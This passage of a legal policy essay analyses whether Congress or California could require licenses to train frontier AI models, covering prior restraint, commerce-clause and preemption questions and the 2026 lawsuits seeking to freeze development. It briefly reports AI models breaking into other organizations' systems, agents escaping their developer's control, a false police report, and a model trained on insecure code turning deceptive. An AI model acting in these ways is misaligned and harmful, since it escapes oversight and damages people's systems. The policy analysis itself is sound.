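*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets the strictest procedural rules. Maryland required theaters to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Until a judge rules, the censor can block the film only for a short, fixed period, and the judge must rule promptly.

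The Court relaxed these rules somewhat in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses. The ordinance required city inspectors to approve the premises first but did not ensure that they did so in time. The lead opinion, by three justices, required a decision within a fixed period and prompt access to a court. It did not require the city to start the lawsuit, partly because officials were judging the business rather than particular films, and partly because an owner who needed a license to open had a strong incentive to sue. Three other justices would have applied all of *Freedman*.

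*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) is the most favorable of these cases for an AI agency. Chicago required a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged the requirement. The Court unanimously upheld it. *Freedman* did not apply because the rule did not depend on what people planned to say. The city still needed clear standards and effective review in court, so Mark and Scher go slightly too far when they write that a content-neutral system needs no procedural safeguards.

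Under the 60-day deadline suggested earlier, a developer must keep waiting if the agency is late. If the license is content-neutral, *Thomas* probably allows this as long as a court can order a prompt decision. If *Freedman* applies instead, this would almost certainly be unconstitutional, because the agency could keep a developer waiting without ever having to justify itself to a judge.

### A license based on compute and security

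Suppose Congress requires a license to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The licensing agency must grant the license if the developer shows that it can protect the model's weights, isolate its test machines and stop the training run.

This rule would probably survive. It would require the same security from a company training a model on medical papers as from one training on political speeches, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. Preventing the theft or escape of models is an important interest. The government can now point to models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organizations' systems during tests, so a developer would have a harder time calling these dangers speculative than before 2026.

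Courts have often upheld rules on software because of what the software does. Mark and Scher cite a court that refused to dismiss an engineer's indictment for illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, although the engineer argued that code is speech. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the ban on breaking digital locks was not aimed at expression, even if it incidentally made some ideas harder to express in code.

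Congress could still undermine this rule by drafting it poorly. If the agency could refuse a license whenever training seemed contrary to "national security", the standard would be about as vague as the one in *Bernstein*. The security condition could also ban open-weight models in effect, if it required developers to keep their weights secret forever. The law should require developers to protect their weights from theft without deciding whether they may later release them.

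### A license based on tests for dangerous outputs

Suppose the agency also tests the developer's previous model and saved copies of the new one during training, and must refuse or suspend the license if a model gives real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A license that depends on a model's answers is riskier because officials would decide which answers are too dangerous. A test that penalizes answers about making a pathogen depends on their subject, so a court that considers outputs speech would probably apply strict scrutiny. Having to read the answers would not alone make the rule content-based. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that different rules for signs on and off a business's premises were facially content-neutral, even though an inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied.

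Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They compare the rule with the law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for foreign terrorist groups, even training in peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The Court did not require proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a biological weapons test fits this precedent well but that a court might find the risk of losing control of a model too abstract. To tailor the rule narrowly, they suggest starting with the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies.

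The comparison has limits. The law in *Holder* covered only help given to known terrorist groups or in coordination with them, and people could still speak independently about the same subjects. Most chatbot users are not terrorists. The federal law against teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction also applies only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. An output test would penalize the developer without evidence of such intent or knowledge.

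Critics could also argue that the tests would change what models say on other subjects. Mark and Scher describe research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also worsen some political biases. Training a model to pass a government test might make it refuse to discuss lawful topics such as vaccine research.

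The agency could reduce the risk by testing a model's actions instead of its speech. If a model breaks into a test computer, the commands it sends are instructions to a machine, which *Corley* treated as outside the First Amendment. Tests for biological weapons are harder to write this way, because the dangerous output is often an explanation. Altman suggested in 2023 that the ability to manipulate people's beliefs might be a reason to require a license, but a test for persuasion would be the worst choice, because an official would have to decide which arguments were too convincing.

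Since a court might find the rule content-based, Congress should include all the *Freedman* safeguards. The agency would have to go to court within a fixed period and prove the danger, and the court would have to rule quickly.

### A ban on publishing weights

Finally, suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

This rule restricts publication itself, and it applies to every large model, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. It would ban publishing a large weather model as well as a model that can design a virus. Companies could still sell access to their models, but outside researchers would lose their only way to inspect and modify full models on their own machines.

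The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT (2024)) advised officials that the First Amendment might require them to tailor any such restrictions. In an earlier case about Defense Distributed's gun files, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF (2015)) similarly argued that computer-readable designs are speech and that government review before publication was an unlawful prior restraint.

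A court order against a planned release would be a prior restraint, but a ban that punishes a developer after it publishes is not, strictly speaking. The Supreme Court refused to issue such an order in the Pentagon Papers case (1971), when the government wanted to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, however, a federal judge blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

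The government's best precedent is *Corley*, which upheld a ban on posting a program because of what the program did. Publication also can't be undone, so punishing it afterward is much less useful. If other courts adopt the Third Circuit's view of functional code and apply it to weights, the ban on publishing weights could be legally safer than a license based on outputs. For now it is the riskiest of the three rules, because its defense depends heavily on the unsettled claim that weights are not speech. If that claim fails, the government will have to justify banning so many harmless models.

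Congress could narrow the ban by requiring a decision on each model. The agency would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to show a court that publishing the model would give substantial help to someone planning mass murder. If the agency failed to show this, the developer could publish.

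## Could California require a license on its own?

California could probably require a license for training done in the state or directed from it. It would have more trouble regulating a Texas company that trains in Texas, and Congress could override any California licensing requirement by passing a law. No state requires developers to get permission to train, though New York is registering large frontier developers and Illinois will require audits.

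### The power to protect public safety

Congress can act only under a power that the Constitution gives it, such as the power over interstate commerce. States have general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court relied on this power to uphold a state law against practicing medicine without a license. The police power is still the basis for most professional licenses.

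A law meant to keep models from helping terrorists or breaking into hospital computers fits easily within the state's police power, and a court would not ask whether the Legislature had chosen the best method. The First Amendment limits California as it limits Congress, and the Commerce Clause and federal statutes add limits that apply only to states.

### Interstate commerce

Courts have long held that the Commerce Clause also restricts the states, even where Congress has not legislated. This restriction is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer could use it to argue that a California license discriminated against out-of-state companies, controlled business in other states, or burdened interstate commerce too heavily.

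The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork in the state, wherever it was produced, if the breeding pigs lived in pens too small to turn around in. California gets almost all its pork from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The pork industry challenged the law in court and lost.

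A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to favor its own. The pork producers who challenged Proposition 12 conceded that it treated all farmers alike. A California license would pass this test too if everyone faced the same rules and fees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so nobody could easily accuse the state of protecting local companies. The license could fail the test if the Legislature charged out-of-state companies more or had local applications reviewed first.

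**Control of business elsewhere.** The producers' main argument in *Ross* was that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. But the Court left open the objection that a state cannot directly regulate transactions between people with no connection to it. Four justices had relied on that reasoning in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), when the Court struck down an Illinois law regulating corporate takeovers that could apply even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois.

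**Burden.** Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The producers lost on this point 5–4. Four of the five justices thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Three of the five thought that judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Six of the nine justices wanted to keep the balancing test, so a developer could still use it.

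California could point to a more conventional benefit than it did for its pork law, because courts are used to laws that prevent deaths and property damage. It would still need evidence. Iowa banned certain long trucks for safety reasons but lost a case in 1981 because it could not show that they were more dangerous than shorter ones. The Legislature should therefore hold hearings on the 2026 laboratory incidents and explain how each license condition would have helped.

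A court would worry more about conflicting rules from several states than about the cost of one license. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. If California told a developer to delete every copy of a suspended model while New York told it to keep a copy as evidence, the developer could not obey both, and a court would have good reason to strike down at least one of the rules.

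### Three ways to draw the boundary

How strong these objections are depends on what connects a training run to California. The table shows how three versions of a license would apply to a run on chips in Texas.

| The license covers | A San Francisco company training in Texas | A Texas company training in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on chips in California | No | No |
| Runs that people in California direct | Yes | No |
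| Models that anyone sells in California | Yes, if it sells the model there | Yes, if it sells the model there |

A license for training runs on chips in California is the legally safest option, since the state would be regulating machines within its borders. But it would miss many important runs. OpenAI, for instance, has its headquarters in San Francisco but uses a very large data center complex in Abilene, Texas.

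The state could cover more training runs by licensing the people who direct them. If engineers in San Francisco choose the data, start the run and decide when to stop it, much of the regulated conduct happens in California. A developer would cite a 2015 decision in which the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that made art sellers living in the state pay artists a royalty even on sales in New York. That decision is a real obstacle, though *Ross* has weakened some of its reasoning, and a San Francisco team running a Texas data center does far more of its work in California than the art sellers did in those sales. A company could avoid this license by moving the team out of California.

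A license that depends on sales would work like Proposition 12. California would prohibit anyone from selling access in the state to a model that its developer had trained without a license. The penalty should be for the sale. If California instead fined a Texas company for the training itself, even if the company never did business in California, courts would probably strike down the law for the same reason as the one in *Edgar*.

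This version has two weaknesses. The burden could be heavier than in *Ross*, because a farmer can raise only some pigs under California's rules, while a developer that wants to sell in California must train the whole model under those rules or train a separate one. The law would also never apply to models that companies keep in-house, although the risks of theft and internal use are the best reasons to require a license before training. The Legislature would do better to cover training runs directed from California and apply the sales rule to everyone else.

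### Could federal law already block it?

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law. The simplest form of this is express preemption, in which Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. Congress has not passed such a statute for AI training. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill.

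Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that states cannot regulate it at all, even with rules that agree with federal law. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because California had an economic reason for it: plants with nowhere to send their waste could become expensive failures. The Court would not have let the state regulate reactor safety itself. There is currently no comparable federal licensing system for AI training. If Congress created one as detailed as the system for reactors, a California license based on safety might be preempted even if Congress never mentioned the states.

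Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. An ordinary California license would create no such conflict today, but a carelessly drafted license condition could. For example, if California required a developer to share its model weights with a foreign testing company and the Commerce Department refused an export license, the developer could not comply with California's rule without violating federal law.

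The lack of a federal license requirement does not by itself conflict with a state requirement. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory federal licensing, but it creates no right to train without a state license. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not bar a state-law suit over a boat that lacked one.

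### What Executive Order 14365 can do

President Trump's main attempt to restrain state AI laws is Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He signed it on December 11, 2025, arguing that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups. The order cannot repeal a California statute. The president can tell federal officials to sue California, but a judge has to decide whether the law is invalid.

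The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing, among other things, that these laws interfere with interstate commerce or are preempted by existing federal regulations. After *Ross*, the commerce argument is weaker than the order implies, at least against an even-handed law. The preemption argument requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state's, and no federal regulation covers training licenses.

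Trump also told two agencies to look for conflicts with state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A law about communications probably does not give the commission power over the training of AI models, and even a valid disclosure standard might not override a state licensing requirement. The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs, but a license based on security and containment would not require such changes.

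The order also threatens states' federal funding. It directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the broadband grant money left over after they have paid for building networks. It also directed other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it received the money.

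The president needs authority from Congress to add such conditions. In 2018, in a case brought by San Francisco, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had not authorized Trump to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials. The order limits the broadband condition to what federal law allows. But a governor who needs the money soon may not want to wait two years for a ruling.

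**Foreign policy.** Trump's lawyers could argue that a California license would weaken the United States in its competition with China. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in 2003, when it struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe during the Nazi era. The law interfered with agreements that presidents had negotiated with Germany and other countries for handling claims on those policies. A domestic order calling for light regulation gives Trump's lawyers a much weaker argument, because it does not carry out an agreement with another country.

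The Justice Department has set up the task force, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53, which remains in force, and no agency appears to have withheld money from the state over an AI law. In December 2025, however, a private company, xAI, went to court to challenge AB 2013, California's law on training data, arguing that it compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets.

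The order also called for a bill that would preempt state AI laws, except those on certain subjects, including computing and data center infrastructure. California could try to use that exception by attaching its safety conditions to a permit for the data center instead of the training run. However, the exception limits only what the administration recommends, and Congress doesn't have to include it.

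### What the federal bills would do to a California license

The clearest threat to a California license is section 121 of the June 2026 House discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would bar states from creating, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development to include setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding before deployment whether a model meets safety thresholds. This clause would void a California training license, even one for models far below the 10^26 threshold, because it covers models of every size.

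The bar would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and California could then license training. In the meantime, states could still regulate models after deployment, including how companies offer and distribute them.

California might try to use that exception with a license based on sales, but it has lost a similar argument. Federal law bars states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouse operations. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that it was regulating only sales. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the sales ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate. A ban on selling models trained without a California license would look much like that ban.

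The wording gives California slightly more room to regulate internal use. Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Section 121 defines it separately, as making a model available for "use," and does not mention third parties. The state could argue that a company deploys a model when it makes it available to its own staff, and require a license for that step. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a later version could easily change the definition.

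Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an explanatory document from Trahan's office. The document separates laws that the bill would preempt, such as AB 2013, from the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the bill would "federalize". The draft bill does not make this distinction. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, but states could not add a license. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill turned the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum.

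Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act would also override many state rules on frontier safety, likely including a California license justified by catastrophic risk. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' unpublished draft would override state AI laws too. Its effect would depend on whether it displaced every state AI law or only those on the same subjects. None of these proposals limits California unless Congress enacts it.

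### What California would have to enact

A California agency has only the powers that state law gives it, and no agency now has the power to license AI training. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, could not start requiring developers to apply for a license. A governor could not create a general license by executive order either. The governor could have the state buy AI only from developers that hold a certain certificate, but developers could give up the state's business and keep training without one.

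The Legislature could create the license by majority vote in both houses, with the governor's signature. Voters could also create it by ballot initiative, the method they used to pass Proposition 12. No California bill or ballot measure of 2025 or 2026 appears to have proposed a general license to train. SB 813 came closest in form, but under it the state approves auditors. The measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media promoted in January 2026 concerned children's use of chatbots. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027, so the next attempt would go to a different governor.

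The statute would have to name an agency. The Government Operations Agency is already working on standards for AI auditors, but a new body like the Frontier Model Division proposed in the first version of SB 1047 might be better because it could hire specialists. As with a federal license, the Legislature should decide the main questions and leave the technical details to the agency.

**Rulemaking.** The agency would write its rules under California's Administrative Procedure Act. It must publish a proposal, take comments for at least 45 days, and usually allow 15 more days of comment if it makes substantial changes. The Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to check, among other things, that the rule is clear, necessary and within the agency's authority. If the rule would have an economic impact above $50 million in a year, the agency must also send an economic analysis to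 the Department of Finance at least 60 days before publishing the proposal. The impact of a training license would probably exceed that amount, because a 30-day wait could cost one developer as much as $65 million.

These steps take about 160 days in total, more than twice as long as a 69-day training run, not counting time to draft the rule or answer comments. Rules also normally take effect only on the first day of a quarter. The state's privacy agency took about ten months to get its rules on automated decisions from formal proposal to approval in September 2025.

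California agencies have less freedom than federal ones to avoid these delays by issuing guidance. If an agency applies a general standard that it has not adopted through the formal process, a court can refuse to enforce the standard as an "underground regulation." An emergency rule is faster, since the Office of Administrative Law reviews it within ten days, but it normally lasts only 180 days and the agency must show that an emergency exists. The Legislature could solve this by letting the licensing agency update its tests and security standards under a shorter procedure.

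### When a license fee becomes a tax

The agency would need money, and developers could afford to provide it. But Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, treats every state charge as a tax unless it fits an exception. The Legislature can raise a tax only with a two-thirds vote in each house (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate).

One exception covers the state's reasonable costs of issuing licenses, investigating, inspecting and enforcing the rules. The state must prove that the fee raises no more than it needs for these purposes, and that each payer's share is reasonably related to the burden that payer creates or the benefit it receives.

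Suppose the agency spends $40 million a year and receives 20 applications that take about equal work. A fee of $2 million per application would cover its costs, and the Legislature could authorize it by majority vote. If the state instead charged $10 million and spent the other $8 million on a public computing cluster or on retraining workers, the fee would be a tax and the bill would need many more votes, even though the developer might barely notice the difference on a $125 million training run.

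A fee based on training compute could also fail. A run ten times as large may not take ten times as long to review, and the state would need evidence that it does to charge ten times as much. Billing developers for the hours officials spend on each application would be easier to defend. Voters could avoid the two-thirds rule by adopting a statewide tax through an initiative, which needs only a simple majority.

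### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to freeze new AI models, a more drastic step than licensing. In ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the Associated Press identified the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The judge had not ruled when the suit became public, and the accusations remain unproven.

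In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the filing date. They also want to stop AI systems from independently directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

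Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with the July escape of OpenAI's agents and lists other incidents, including a false report to Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. These statements may show the companies knew about the risks, but the plaintiffs must also show that the companies are breaking the law.

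California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" or "unfair" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it violates another law, so plaintiffs can base a claim on that law and ask a judge to stop the violation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits' complaint calls five practices unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or property of a whole community.

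The claim about hacking is the strongest because other laws already forbid breaking into computers, although many of them require intent or knowledge. The claim about artificial general intelligence is much weaker. No statute prohibits trying to build it, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that the attempt is a nuisance or unfair in itself.

To have standing, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits told the court that they had diverted resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI, which is a plausible basis for suing. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time countering an Aetna policy it considered unlawful. Such spending counts only if it was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

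The companies may argue that SB 53 already permits them to train. Under a 1999 California Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the Legislature has clearly permitted. This defense is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 only regulates how developers train and release models and does not grant them permission to do so.

A better defense is that judges should leave the question to lawmakers. California courts sometimes decline to issue orders under this law when they would have to make complicated policy or do a regulator's job. In 2007 an appeals court refused to supervise staffing levels at nursing homes for this reason. Deciding how capable AI may become is a far larger policy choice, and the Legislature chose to require transparency from frontier developers only a year earlier.

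Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks the case for this particular order is much harder to make. He notes that society allows aircraft and medicines that it does not fully understand because it can assess and manage their risks. That comparison partly helps the plaintiffs, since new aircraft designs and new drugs need a regulator's approval first.

### Could a judge impose a license?

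A judge could impose something close to a license on companies in a lawsuit. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court issue the orders needed to stop an unlawful practice. An order could forbid a company to start a large training run until an independent monitor had approved its containment and the judge had accepted the monitor's report. The order would meet the definition of a license for that company, which would be in contempt of court if it trained without those approvals.

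The nonprofits have asked for a freeze, which is a ban with no application process. A company could later ask the judge to change the order because the facts had changed, so the freeze might work like a license in practice. But no statute would give the judge a threshold or a standard. If the order limited capability, a modest run with a better algorithm might violate it, while a larger but unsuccessful run might not.

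Florida has asked for an order that looks more like a license. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the state's attorney general wanted a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny. Bot Mutiny also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The lawsuit may therefore have contributed to a halt in training before any judge ruled.

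California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has now sued OpenAI as well. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general, unlike the nonprofits, can seek civil penalties and does not have to show a loss of money or property.

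A settlement is more likely to produce a permission requirement than a contested court order. OpenAI could agree to get an outside monitor's approval of its containment before each large training run, and a judge could make the agreement enforceable. If a judge imposed the same terms over the company's objection, OpenAI would probably appeal, citing the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the limits of a court's role.

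Either way, the requirement would bind only the companies in the case and those acting with them, so a new developer could start the same kind of training run without permission. The House draft would probably still allow such lawsuits, because it preserves state laws of general applicability and common-law remedies. Congress could therefore bar California from requiring a training license without removing a San Francisco judge's power to stop a training run.
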